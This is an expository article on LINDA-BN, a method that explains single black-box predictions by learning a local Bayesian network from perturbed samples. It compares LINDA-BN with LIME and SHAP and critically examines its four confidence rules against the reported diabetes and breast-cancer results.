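# LINDA-BN: Explaining single black-box predictions with Bayesian networks

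## What LINDA-BN is and the ideas it builds on

LINDA-BN (Local Interpretation-Driven Abstract Bayesian Network) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model whose inner workings the user cannot see or follow. It takes one input, such as one patient's measurements, and makes a few hundred slightly altered copies of it. It records the model's label for each copy, then learns a small Bayesian network from the copies and their labels. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows join variables that depend directly on one another, with a probability table for each variable. The prediction is one of the variables, so a reader can see which features connect to it and which connect to each other.

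Catarina Moreira, Yu-Liang Chou, Mythreyi Velmurugan, Chun Ouyang, Renuka Sindhgatta and Peter Bruza designed LINDA-BN at Queensland University of Technology in Brisbane. They posted a preprint in July 2020, and the journal version, *LINDA-BN* (Moreira, Chou and colleagues, 2021), appeared in the November 2021 issue of *Decision Support Systems* (dblp, *Decision Support Systems, Volume 150*, 2021). In an editorial in the same issue, *Interpretable data science for decision making*, Coussement and Benoit (2021) describe an interpretable decision support system by its performance, scalability, comprehensibility, justifiability and actionability.

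Moreira's PhD applied the mathematics of quantum mechanics to human decision-making. She then joined Bruza's team in Brisbane and co-founded a laboratory for explainable AI there. She later turned to the mathematics of causality because, as she told the University of Technology Sydney (2024), her work on explanation was "hitting a wall" without it.

According to Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models*, existing explainers report how strongly each feature bears on a prediction, but not how the features depend on one another or how those dependencies lead to the prediction. LINDA-BN is meant to fill this gap. Earlier explainers built on probabilistic diagrams mostly produced counterfactuals, such as "if your income were above $15,000, you would get the loan". Moreira and colleagues object that these describe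 a different outcome and leave the actual one unexplained.

### Black boxes and local surrogates

Moreira and colleagues call a model a black box if the observer either does not know its internals or knows them but cannot understand them. The first case includes a bank that buys credit scores from a vendor, and the second usually includes an engineer who can print every weight of a deep neural network.

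One answer is to use a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a linear regression. Another is post hoc explanation, which keeps the black box and explains it after training. Many post hoc methods are also model-agnostic, meaning that they only need to feed the model inputs and read its outputs. A post hoc explanation is local when it covers one prediction and may not hold for others.

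A local explanation can reveal faults that an accuracy score does not show. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen messages right. The explanation for one message showed that the classifier was relying on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are incidental words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

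Most explanations of this kind rely on a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box near one input. The black box's decision boundary, the surface in feature space where the predicted label changes, may be too complex for any simple model to match everywhere. But a small stretch of it may be almost straight, so a simple model can match the black box there while being badly wrong elsewhere.

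### LIME and SHAP on one loan application

The authors contrast LINDA-BN with two other explainers, LIME and SHAP. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) calls these the most widely used post hoc explainers. A review of biomedical research from 2017 to 2023, described in Charles Darwin University's *first hype cycle ai development put tech above humans* (2026), also found that SHAP was the most popular method.

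A toy lender makes both methods easy to follow. Suppose its black box uses two facts about an applicant and returns a probability of approval. (A real black box has far too many inputs for a table like this one, which is why anyone needs an explainer.)

| Income | Debt | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|
| high | low | 0.9 |
| high | high | 0.8 |
| low | low | 0.6 |
| low | high | 0.1 |

The applicant has a low income and high debt, scores 0.1, and wants to know why.

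LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, answers with a weighted linear model. It generates perturbed samples, which are altered copies of the input, and obtains the black box's output for each. Copies close to the original get a large weight and distant ones a small weight, by the rule π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the original x and the copy z, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. LIME then looks for the simple model g that minimises

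L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where L measures how badly g imitates the black box f on the weighted samples and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For a linear model the penalty can be a cap on the number of features with non-zero weights.

The loan example has only four possible copies, so no sampling is necessary. The applicant's own row has a weight of 1, each row with one change has a weight of one half, and the row with both changes has a weight of one quarter. The best-fitting linear rule starts at 0.14, adds 0.57 for a high income and adds 0.37 for low debt. The applicant learns that both facts counted against the application and that income counted for more. The rule is only approximate, because it starts at 0.14 where the black box gives 0.10, and its result for an applicant with both advantages is 1.08, which is not a possible probability. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be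 no faithful linear explanation if the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the input.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains the difference between a single prediction and the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divide this difference among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players who contributed unequally. Suppose that half of all applicants have low incomes and half have high debts, independently of each other. The average prediction is then 0.60. Learning that this applicant's income is low lowers the expected score to 0.35, and then learning that the debt is high lowers it to 0.10, so each accounts for a drop of 0.25. If we learn about the debt first, it accounts for a drop of 0.15 and income for 0.35. SHAP averages over the two orders, giving −0.30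 for income and −0.20 for debt, which add up to the full drop from 0.60 to 0.10.

With M features, the same averaging gives feature i the value

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and f(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive way of sharing out a prediction that has three properties. The shares add up to the prediction; a missing feature gets nothing; and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share does not fall. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so practical versions approximate the sum, often by assuming that the features are independent.

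Both methods rank income above debt, but neither shows that the effect of debt depends on income. In the table, high debt lowers the model's output by 0.5 for a low-income applicant and by only 0.1 for a high-income applicant. LIME's single weight for debt and SHAP's share for debt each blend these two figures. Adding more weights of the same kind would not recover them, because each weight describes only one feature.

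### Bayesian networks

Like LIME, LINDA-BN uses perturbed samples, but it fits a Bayesian network to them instead of a linear model. A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles, plus a probability table for each node. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B and B is a child of A. Each node's table gives the probabilities of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

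A network of three nodes can represent the toy lender, with one arrow from Income to Approval and another from Debt to Approval. Income and Debt have no parents, so each needs only its overall frequency, one half. Approval uses the loan table above, which preserves debt's two different effects. Approval is the class variable, the node that represents the black box's predicted label.

The graph allows the probability of any complete set of values to be broken into small factors:

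Pr(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ Pr(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ).

For the lender, this is Pr(Income) × Pr(Debt) × Pr(Approval | Income, Debt). The probability that an applicant has high income and high debt and gets the loan is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.2. Summing such products answers other questions, including backward ones, such as how likely an approved applicant is to have a low income.

A node's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Once these are known, the other nodes in the network provide no further information about it. Suppose the lender's network also had a Postcode node with an arrow into Income. The blanket of Approval would still be Income and Debt. Postcode provides some information about approval while income is unknown, but none once both income and debt are known. Debt belongs to the blanket of Income, although no arrow joins them, because both are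 causes of Approval, and two causes of one effect can become dependent once the effect is known.

### Common-effect and common-cause structures

The lender's network is a common-effect structure, in which arrows run from several features into the class variable. Kitson, Constantinou and colleagues (2021) set out the standard account in *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning*. Two such features are independent as long as the class is unknown and become dependent once it is known. In the loan example, before the decision is known, an applicant has a 50% chance of having a low income, and learning that they have high debt doesn't change it. Among approved applicants, 29% have low incomes, but the figure falls to 11% among those with high debt, because someone who got the loan despite the debt very probably had the income to make up for it. Statisticians call this pattern explaining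 away.

In the preprint, Moreira and colleagues write that the features become independent of the class once the class is known, which does not describe a common-effect structure. They also compare the structure to a linear regression. The comparison is right about the direction of the arrows, but unlike a plain linear regression, a probability table can represent an effect of debt that varies with income.

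In a common-cause structure, the arrows run the other way, from the class variable to the features, and the pattern of dependence reverses. Kitson and colleagues use a small medical network in which cancer leads to both a cloudy X-ray and breathlessness. Breathlessness might have a probability of 0.9 in patients with cancer and 0.05 in other patients. Before the diagnosis, a cloudy X-ray makes breathlessness more likely because it makes cancer more likely. Once a doctor knows the patient has cancer, the probability of breathlessness is 0.9 whatever the X-ray shows. A naive Bayes classifier assumes this structure for all of its features. Moreira and colleagues treat a common-cause structure in a local network as a possible sign that the input lies close to the decision boundary.

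Reading the arrows as causes is generally a mistake. A chain from Income through Approval to Debt implies the same independences as a structure in which Approval is the common cause of Income and Debt, so observational data cannot distinguish the two by their independences. A common-effect structure whose features have no arrow between them does produce a distinctive pattern in the data, but reading it causally still requires further assumptions. Moreira and colleagues warn that people tend to see cause and effect in common-cause structures where the statistics do not support it.

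A network also takes more skill to read than a list of weights. Four years before LINDA-BN, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that machine-learning practitioners may be able to interpret small Bayesian networks, while laypeople may be more comfortable with a few weighted features. The LINDA-BN paper partly concedes this. It distinguishes interpretability, which it defines as extracting symbolic information from a black box, from explainability, the further step of putting that information into a form people understand. It classes LINDA-BN as an interpretability method and leaves generating explanations to future work.

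### The three claimed contributions

Moreira and colleagues claim three advances over earlier post hoc methods:

- The network shows which features contributed to a prediction and, through its conditional probabilities, why they contributed.
- Where a problem has many features, the Markov blanket of the class variable reduces an unreadable network to the features that bear directly on the prediction.
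- Four rules, each tied to a pattern in the network, indicate how much confidence a decision-maker should place in the prediction.

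## How the local network is built

Moreira and colleagues set out the procedure as one short algorithm. It takes an input, the black box, the name of the class variable and two settings with defaults: a perturbation range ε of 0.1 and a sample size of 300. The authors assume that every feature lies on a scale from 0 to 1. The steps are:

1. Make 300 perturbed samples. In each one, pick every feature's value at random from the interval [xᵢ − ε, xᵢ + ε], with all values in the interval equally likely.
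2. Run the black box on each sample and record the label.
3. Sort each continuous feature into four bins, cut at the quartiles.
4. Learn a Bayesian network from the binned features and the labels by greedy hill climbing, a search that improves a graph one arrow at a time.
5. Compute the marginal probabilities, meaning how likely each value of each node is when nothing else is known.
6. Find the Markov blanket of the class variable. Return the whole network if it has at most ten nodes, and otherwise return only the blanket.

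The samples fill a box around the input and have equal weight, whereas LIME gives distant samples less weight. The same ε covers a wider neighbourhood when there are more features, because the corners of the box lie further out. At the default ε, a typical sample is about 0.08 away from the input with two features and about 0.32 away with thirty. Some samples also describe impossible cases. One of the paper's two test datasets, on diabetes, records the number of pregnancies, from 0 to 17. A distance of 0.1 on the rescaled axis is 1.7 pregnancies, so nearly every sample that the black box labels describes a woman with a fractional number of pregnancies.

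Cutting at the quartiles puts 75 samples in each bin, and each bin is about 0.05 wide. The features' marginal probabilities in step 5 are therefore always about 25% per bin, whatever the input and the black box, so only the class variable's marginal is informative. The authors hypothesize that samples around a securely classified input will nearly all get the same label, while samples around an input near the decision boundary will be split. But the class marginal is roughly the share of samples with each label, which can be found by counting the labels. Beyond that count, the network adds the arrows and the conditional probabilities that go with them.

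The ten-node limit includes the class variable. The diabetes data have eight features, so the reader sees the full network. The paper's other dataset, on breast cancer, has thirty, so the reader sees only the Markov blanket. Moreira and colleagues suggest that the blanket could be extended for readers who want more, such as doctors interested in indirect influences.

### How the search scores a graph

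Learning a Bayesian network means finding the graph and filling in the probability tables. Filling in the tables is easy once the graph is fixed, but finding the graph is hard because there are too many possibilities to score them all. With nine nodes, there are about 1.2 quadrillion possible directed graphs without cycles.

Hill climbing starts from one graph, tries every small change to it, and makes the change that raises the score most. It repeats this until no single change helps. *Learning the structure of a Bayesian network*, a tutorial for the Python library pyAgrum, lists the possible changes as inserting, removing or changing an arrow. Each change affects only one or two nodes' tables, so the search doesn't have to recompute the rest of the score. But the search may stop at a graph that no single change improves, even though a better graph exists.

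The score in the preprint is the BIC, short for Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = Σᵢ [ log Pr(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ) − (log n / 2) × |Θᵢ| ],

where n is the number of samples and |Θᵢ| is the number of free probabilities in the table of node i. The first term, summed over all the samples, is the log-likelihood. It rises as the network makes the observed samples more probable. The second term is a penalty for complexity. With 300 samples and natural logarithms, each free probability costs 2.85 units.

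The penalty for adding an arrow therefore depends on how much the arrow enlarges a probability table. A class variable with two values and no parents needs one free probability. With one four-bin feature as its parent, it needs four, one per bin, and each further four-bin parent multiplies that number by four.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose the black box returns class 1 whenever x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, and the input is (0.52, 0.52). The prediction is class 1, but the boundary is close. The samples fill a square from 0.42 to 0.62 on each axis, and the boundary cuts off one corner of it, so about 68% of samples get class 1. The share varies a great deal with x₁:

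| Bin of x₁ | Share of samples in class 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.42 to 0.47 | 32.5% |
| 0.47 to 0.52 | 57.5% |
| 0.52 to 0.57 | 82.5% |
| 0.57 to 0.62 | 99.5% |

(These are expected shares, and so are the scores below. A real draw of 300 samples would differ a little.)

An arrow from x₁ into the class variable raises the log-likelihood by about 52 units. The search accepts it because its three extra free probabilities add a penalty of only 8.6. A second arrow, from x₂ into the class, raises the log-likelihood by about 93 units because the two features together almost determine the label. Its penalty is 34 because the table grows from four rows to sixteen. An arrow between x₁ and x₂ would add a penalty of 26 and barely raise the log-likelihood, so the search stops. The resulting common-effect graph scores 103 units more than the graph with no arrows and is a sensible picture of the black box.

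The search can also end at a worse graph. A single arrow between x₁ and the class has the same score in either direction, since both versions add three free probabilities and fit the data equally well. The software has to break the tie, perhaps by the order in which the features are listed. Suppose it points the arrow from the class to x₁, then breaks a second tie by pointing another arrow from the class to x₂. The result is a common-cause graph, which scores only 88. Reversing one of its arrows leaves the score unchanged, removing one lowers it, and adding an arrow between x₁ and x₂ would add 40 units to the score but subtract 51. The search would have to reverse both arrows to reach the better graph, but it considers one change at a time, so it gets stuck if it accepts only changes that raise the score.

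LINDA-BN treats a common-cause graph as a sign that a decision boundary is nearby. The tie weakens this interpretation, because in this case the same input, black box and samples can produce either graph. An implementation could avoid the tie by forbidding arrows out of the class, but then common-cause graphs would never appear, and LINDA-BN would lose this sign of a nearby boundary.

If the input is instead (0.60, 0.60), the samples run from 0.50 to 0.70 on each axis, every pair adds up to more than 1, and all 300 samples get class 1. Because the class never varies, no arrow can improve the fit for the class variable, so BIC leaves it unconnected. The black box is very stable around this input, yet the paper's Rule 2 treats an isolated class variable as the sign of an unreliable prediction.

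A feature outside the class variable's Markov blanket can still affect the classification, so the preprint also goes too far in calling such a feature completely irrelevant. For the second input, the black box still adds x₁ to x₂, and its answer would change if either fell far enough. A missing feature had no effect large enough for the search to detect within the sampled box and with this many samples.

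### Links between features

The sampling step picks each feature's value at random, independently of the others, so the samples lose any correlations in the original data. This makes the claim that the network shows how features depend on one another hard to defend.

In the breast cancer data, for example, the thirty features include the average radius, perimeter and area of the cell nuclei in a tissue sample. These are almost perfectly correlated in real patients, but a perturbed sample can have a larger radius and a smaller perimeter than the original. Perturbation removes this geometric relationship before the network is built, so an arrow between radius and perimeter in a LINDA-BN network could not represent it.

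Chance could produce such an arrow, but only very rarely under the score as printed. The score applies a penalty of 26 units for linking two four-bin features, and random variation in 300 samples would offset that penalty in fewer than one in a million unrelated pairs.

The other possible origin is the black box itself, through explaining away. Among the first example's samples that got class 0, 53% have x₂ in its lowest bin. Among those that also have x₁ between 0.52 and 0.57, 97% do, because a sample with a fairly high x₁ gets class 0 only if x₂ is very low. A common-effect graph captures this dependence without an arrow between x₁ and x₂. The common-cause graph needs that arrow, and with 300 samples the penalty for adding it exceeds the gain. With 600 samples, the gain would double to 81 units while the penalty would rise only to 58, so the search would link the two features directly,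 even though the algorithm sampled them independently and the black box hadn't changed.

A link between two features is evidence of how the black box combines them. The black box may also have learned some of the correlations in its training data, and its labels may partly reflect them. But a doctor who wants to know how radius and perimeter are related in patients would need to examine the patients' data.

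### The breast cancer network

The preprint gives one example for complex problems, a correctly classified tumour from the breast cancer data. The full network is too tangled to read, but its Markov blanket is simple, with six features pointing into the class variable. Moreira and colleagues say that the samples show "full confidence" in the diagnosis, and they present the case as a prediction that deserves high trust.

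It is difficult to see how the printed score could produce this graph. The costs, for four bins and 300 samples, are these:

| Features pointing into the class | Free probabilities in its table | Total penalty for the arrows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 16 | 43 |
| 3 | 64 | 180 |
| 4 | 256 | 727 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 11,679 |

The class variable can gain at most 208 units (300 × log 2), and only if the labels are evenly split and the features predict every one perfectly. The penalty for a fourth arrow into the class is 548 units, so the search should never accept it. Six arrows would need about 30,000 samples, a hundred times the default. Even the third arrow carries a large penalty of 137 units. A feature that plainly matters to the black box might get no arrow into the class but get one out of it, where the penalty is only 8.6 units. This is another reason not to read much into an arrow's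 direction.

The paper's remark about full confidence makes the puzzle harder to explain, because if nearly all the samples got the same label, there was little to predict. With 99% of labels the same, any set of features could gain at most 17 units, enough for only one arrow into the class.

It is also odd to describe the full network as too complex for a human to read. If the features are independent in the samples and chance links are this rare, most of the thirty features should have no arrows, or at most one to or from the class.

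Different settings could account for some of this. pyAgrum lets its user choose the scoring function, the prior (assumptions about the probabilities that the software mixes with the data) and constraints such as forbidden arrows. One alternative score, the AIC, has a penalty of only 1 unit per free probability, but the penalty for four arrows would still total 255 units, more than the 208 available. Two bins per feature would reduce the penalty for six arrows to 180, which would help only if the labels were close to evenly split. Another possibility is that all 300 labels were identical and the software treated the class as having a single value. The class's table would then have no free probabilities, and arrows into it would not change the score. Six of them could appear through tie-breaking or rounding, and they would contain no information about the diagnosis.

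Moreira and colleagues released the notebooks for their experiments in a public repository called LINDA_DSS. The preprint does not give the score, prior or binning used for this graph, and the graph's mismatch with the printed method remains unresolved. Until someone resolves that mismatch, the six features are weak evidence about what drove the diagnosis.

### What an arrow means

An arrow in a LINDA-BN network stands for a statistical association among the perturbed samples. An arrow from the class variable to x₁ cannot mean that the label changed x₁, because the algorithm chose x₁ before the black box produced the label. This supports the paper's warning against reading common-cause graphs causally.

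Because the algorithm sets the features at random, as an experimenter would, the samples can show that a feature affects the label, not just that the two are correlated. If the label varies with x₁ by more than chance, the black box responds to x₁ near this input, whichever way the arrow between them points. This applies only to the model's behavior, so a network that links glucose to a "diabetes" label is no evidence about what causes diabetes.

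Moreira and colleagues expect readers to interpret the graph by abduction, the philosopher C. S. Peirce's term for reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. A reader looks at the label and its Markov blanket, then settles on the simplest likely explanation of how one led to the other. The authors acknowledge that abduction offers no certainty. It also encourages the causal reading they warn against, since the simplest explanation of a link is usually that one thing caused the other.

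Four of LINDA-BN's six designers took a firmer position on causes soon afterwards. In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) argue that explainers that cannot separate correlation from causation may give people poor or even wrong explanations. They criticize local surrogates for approximating a black box through correlations instead of reflecting its actual mechanism. They consider causability a necessary condition for explanations that people can understand. The term comes from earlier work on AI in medicine and means the extent to which an explanation gives a human expert causal understanding effectively, efficiently and to the expert's satisfaction in a particular setting.

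LINDA-BN is also a local surrogate, so the criticism applies to it, although its random sampling makes it better suited to describing the model than the world. The review gives the example of deep-learning models for reading X-rays that had learned to detect a metal token technicians use when taking the images, and the token affected their predictions. An explainer that linked the token to the diagnosis would describe the model correctly but would badly mislead a doctor who took the link for medical knowledge.

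## The four rules for judging a prediction, and how they were tested

Moreira and colleagues regard the four rules as LINDA-BN's major contribution. Each rule pairs a pattern in the local network with advice for the person who has to act on the prediction. In the table, c is the label the black box gave the input, and Pr(Class = c) is the class variable's marginal probability, roughly the share of samples with label c.

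| Rule | Pattern in the network | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. High confidence | The class variable is in a common-effect structure, and Pr(Class = c) is close to 1 | Trust the prediction and use the Markov blanket to explain it |
| 2. Unreliable | The class variable is independent of every feature | Treat the prediction as incorrect |
| 3. Contrast effect | The network favors a different label from c | The input is very close to the decision boundary, so check whether the features in the Markov blanket justify the label |
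| 4. Uncertainty | The network favors c, but Pr(Class = c) is well below 1 | The input is near the boundary, so make the same check |

Predictions under Rule 3 or Rule 4 carry a warning and are called flagged predictions below.

The preprint gives no number for "close to 1" or "well below 1". In the earlier two-feature example, 68% of the samples around (0.52, 0.52) got the same label as the input, so the input clearly falls under Rule 4. If the share were 93%, the input could fall under Rule 1 or Rule 4, depending on where the user sets the cutoff. The rules overlap, since an isolated class variable with evenly split labels fits both Rule 2 and Rule 4. They also leave gaps, since no rule covers a common-cause structure with nearly unanimous labels.

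### The conflict between Rules 1 and 2

Rule 2 assumes that a prediction should depend on the features. If it doesn't, the paper infers that the black box has generalized badly and its label is wrong. This would make sense for a black box whose labels flip haphazardly around the input. But an input deep inside a decision region, such as (0.60, 0.60) in the earlier example, produces the same pattern, so Rule 2 would reject the black box's most stable predictions.

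The class variable also stays isolated, and Rule 2 applies, if six or fewer of the 300 samples get the other label. Under the BIC score as printed, any arrow to or from the class variable has a penalty of at least 8.6 units. With so few samples in the other class, no single feature can raise the log-likelihood by that much, even if all six fall in the same bin. An input with seven samples in the other class could get an arrow and qualify for high confidence, while an input with none would count as misclassified.

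When the authors made the perturbation range ε very small, 92% of the diabetes predictions fell under Rule 1. They explain that such a small neighborhood rarely reaches a decision boundary, so nearly all the labels agree. But according to the printed score and the wording of the rules, most of those predictions should have fallen under Rule 2.

The experiments probably used a different test from the one described in the text. The notebooks may have sorted predictions by label share, or the software may have drawn arrows to a class with only one value, which the score would not penalize. In either case, Rule 1 in the results probably means that nearly all the samples got the same label as the input. That is a more sensible criterion than the one in the text, but checking it doesn't require a Bayesian network.

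The preprint's only example of Rule 2 is a case from the diabetes test set at ε = 0.25, which the black box had indeed misclassified. One case is too little evidence to support a rule for labelling predictions incorrect.

### When the samples contradict the prediction

Rule 3 applies when most of the samples around an input get a different label from the input. If the decision boundary is straight and the samples spread evenly in all directions, this can happen only by chance. Every possible sample across the boundary has a mirror image on the opposite side of the input, and that image is always on the input's side of the boundary, so at least half of the neighborhood must share the input's label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that, with a straight boundary between two classes, the majority label among copies of the input with added Gaussian noise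 always matches the input's own.

A bent boundary can produce a contrast effect. Suppose a black box returns class 1 only if x₁ and x₂ both exceed 0.5, and the input is (0.52, 0.52). Each feature of a sample has a 60% chance of exceeding 0.5, so only 36% of the samples get class 1. The black box predicts class 1 for the input, but the network favors class 0, so Rule 3 applies.

With more features, this can happen further from the boundary. If ten features must all exceed 0.5 and the input has 0.58 on each, a sample exceeds 0.5 on any one feature with probability 0.9 and on all ten with probability 0.35. About two-thirds of the samples then get the other label, even though the input is well above every threshold. The paper's claim that Rule 3 marks inputs "very close" to the boundary is therefore unreliable when there are many features.

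An input can also fall under Rule 3 by chance. If the true share of samples with the input's label is 52%, most of the samples in a draw of 300 will have the other label nearly one time in four. A second run on the same input could easily turn Rule 3 into Rule 4. The advice is the same for both, so the switch matters little to a user, but it matters to anyone who treats a contrast effect as a sign of error.

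The preprint is inconsistent on that last point. The definition of Rule 3 allows for the input to be "correctly or incorrectly classified", while the conclusion lists the same pattern as "suggesting a misclassification". The definition is safer because the samples around the input (0.52, 0.52) show the shape of the black box's boundary but contain no information about the input's true class.

### What the network adds to a count of labels

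Rules 3 and 4 depend only on the class marginal, so a program could apply them by counting labels, without learning a network. Rule 1 also depends on the direction of the arrows, but direction adds little because an arrow into the class and an arrow out of it often get the same score.

LINDA-BN would presumably treat the rules as only the start of the assessment. A flag directs the user to the Markov blanket, the set of features that matter near this input. A doctor who sees there that an uncertain diabetes label depends mainly on glucose could repeat the glucose test, but would not know to do so from a count of labels.

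This defense is fair when a few features dominate, but weaker when many features each contribute a little. If a black box adds up thirty features with equal weights and the input lies on the boundary, each feature would raise the log-likelihood by less than 5 units on average, while adding an arrow requires a gain of 8.6. The network would typically link the class to two or three features whose gains happened to be unusually large in that sample, and a reader would take them for the main reasons behind the prediction. The preprint's experiments count how often each rule applied, but do not examine whether reading the blanket helps anyone tell right predictions from wrong ones.

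### Two datasets and the choice of ε

Moreira and colleagues tested the rules on two public datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the Pima Indians diabetes data and the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data. Both had many more cases of one class than the other, so the researchers balanced them before training. They then searched over neural network designs and kept the most accurate one for each dataset. The diabetes model has five hidden layers and an accuracy of 73.8%, and the breast cancer model has four hidden layers and an accuracy of 98.4%. Every hidden layer has twelve neurons.

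The authors varied ε from 0 to 1 and recorded how many predictions fell under each rule. In the diabetes data, widening the neighborhood moved predictions from Rule 1 to Rule 4. At ε = 0.5, almost 90% of predictions had lost their high-confidence status, and almost 80% fell under Rule 4. Rule 2 appeared only when ε was above 0.2. In the breast cancer data, widening the neighborhood mostly increased the number of predictions under Rule 3, and Rule 2 never appeared.

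LINDA-BN attributes this difference to the accuracy of the breast cancer model, but accuracy cannot be the direct cause, because the network is learned from the black box's labels, not the true ones. The shape of the decision regions is a more likely explanation. At ε = 0.5, the samples around an input in the middle of every scale cover the whole feature space. If one label occupies most of that space, it will dominate the samples even around many inputs that have the other label, and those inputs will fall under Rule 3.

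The authors chose ε = 0.1 because they wanted networks that were mostly confident but could still flag possible errors. No value of ε is correct in itself, and a larger one produces more warnings. They chose it after seeing results that included the diabetes test set, so the test figures below are not a fully independent check of the setting.

### How often the flags were right

The preprint reports the percentage of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives that fell under each rule. The black box labeled the true positives and true negatives correctly and the other two groups incorrectly. In the diabetes data, a false positive is a person without diabetes whom the black box labeled as diabetic.

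The preprint does not give the size of the groups, but the percentages allow a good inference. For example, 19.35% and 6.45% of the false negatives in the diabetes training set fell under Rules 4 and 3, and these are 6 and 2 out of 31. The smallest groups that fit all the figures add up to 188 people with diabetes and 186 without, as one would expect from a balanced dataset. The inferred counts are these:

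| Diabetes, training set | Rule 1 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 136 (87%) | 13 (8%) | 8 (5%) | 157 |
| True negatives | 115 (91%) | 2 (2%) | 10 (8%) | 127 |
| False positives | 45 (76%) | 7 (12%) | 7 (12%) | 59 |
| False negatives | 23 (74%) | 2 (6%) | 6 (19%) | 31 |

No prediction fell under Rule 2. Of the 55 flagged predictions, 22 (40%) were wrong, compared with 68 of the 319 (21%) under Rule 1. A gap this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand, so the flags contain some information. A doctor who rechecked the 55 flagged cases would find 22 errors, compared with about 13 in 55 cases picked at random.

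But the flags caught only 22 of the 90 errors, and the other 68 were labeled "high confidence". The paper acknowledges that many misclassified points fell under Rule 1 and that the network offered little insight into why they were wrong. The rules measure whether the black box would give nearby inputs the same label, so they can miss an error when the black box is wrong across the whole neighborhood.

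In the diabetes training set, most predictions under Rules 3 and 4 were correct (15 of 24 and 18 of 31, respectively), although Moreira and colleagues conclude that most predictions under these rules were errors. They compare percentages within groups, and Rule 3 covered 12% of false positives but 8% of true positives. Because there were far more true positives overall, Rule 3 still flagged 13 true positives and 7 false positives. The percentages within groups don't show how many flagged predictions are wrong, which is what a user who sees a flag needs to know.

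In the diabetes test set, even the comparison within groups is reversed for Rule 3, which covered 18% of true positives, 14% of false positives and no false negatives. The percentages fit a test set of 80 people, half of them with diabetes, of whom the black box classified 59 correctly. These counts also match the reported accuracy of 73.8%. On these inferred counts, 7 of 16 flagged predictions were wrong, compared with 14 of 64 under Rule 1. The proportions are close to those in the training set, but 16 cases are too few to show much on their own.

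The breast cancer results are more mixed. In the training set, the flags caught 5 of an inferred 6 false negatives, the best result in the preprint. They caught none of the false positives, which all fell under Rule 1. The flags also marked 17 of 140 true negatives and 1 true positive, so 5 of the 23 flagged predictions (22%) were wrong. The number of false positives can't be calculated from the reported 100%, but it would be about ten if the set were roughly balanced, in which case fewer than 5% of Rule 1 predictions were wrong. Flagged predictions were therefore considerably more likely to be wrong than Rule 1 predictions, although most flags were false alarms.

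The test set results do not support the flags. The reported accuracy of 98.4% is consistent with one error in 64 cases. That error was a false positive under Rule 1, while Rules 3 and 4 flagged six true negatives. The preprint states that all correct breast cancer predictions fell under Rule 1, but its table lists only 88% of true negatives under that rule in training and 83% in the test set.

Across both sets, 28 of the 29 breast cancer flags fell on inputs that the black box had labeled negative. This suggests that the flags mostly reflect the geometry of the model's negative region. They caught false negatives and missed false positives because, of the two, only false negatives lie in that region.

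### The missing baseline

Both neural networks end in a softmax layer, which gives a probability for each label. A probability of 0.55 for "diabetes" already indicates an uncertain prediction, and reading it requires no extra samples. LINDA-BN uses only the label for each sample, and the preprint does not compare its flags with the softmax probabilities. A natural comparison would be to count the errors among the 55 diabetes training predictions with the lowest softmax probability. If there were 22 or more, the rules would be no better at finding errors than the softmax probability alone.

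Evidence from image classifiers suggests that the softmax probability would be hard to beat at telling correct predictions from errors. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six mild changes to each image, such as a slight blur or a two-degree rotation, and recorded how often the predicted label stayed the same. This measure, label stability, is similar to the label share in LINDA-BN. They evaluated each signal by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen error. Guessing gives 0.5. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, label stability scored 0.700 and the softmax probability 0.876. Among predictions with a softmax probability of at least 0.9, label stability scored only 0.508.

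Kalita and Singh explain the result through the margin, the gap between a model's two highest scores before softmax. They prove that a small change can flip the label only if it moves the scores far enough to close that gap. The original prediction already gives the margin, so label stability adds information only if the scores tend to move by different amounts for right and wrong predictions that start with the same scores. Among predictions with similar margins, the size of the movement barely separated right from wrong (AUROC 0.515).

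They also found many stable errors. On a set of retinal scans, their models were right only 57% to 66% of the time but kept the same label under 91% to 94% of the changes. The 68 diabetes errors under Rule 1 follow the same pattern.

These results may not carry over fully to LINDA-BN, because 300 samples measure stability more finely than six changes to an image, and tables of medical measurements differ from photographs. Kalita and Singh also found that consistency adds information when something has corrupted the model's confidence. It separated images altered by an attacker from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.37 for softmax. *RAT* (2025) offers more direct counter-evidence, since a score based on robust radius, the distance an input can move before its label changes, beat the softmax baseline on many tests of error detection. LINDA-BN could produce a rough version of this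 score by increasing ε until the labels begin to change, instead of fixing it at 0.1.

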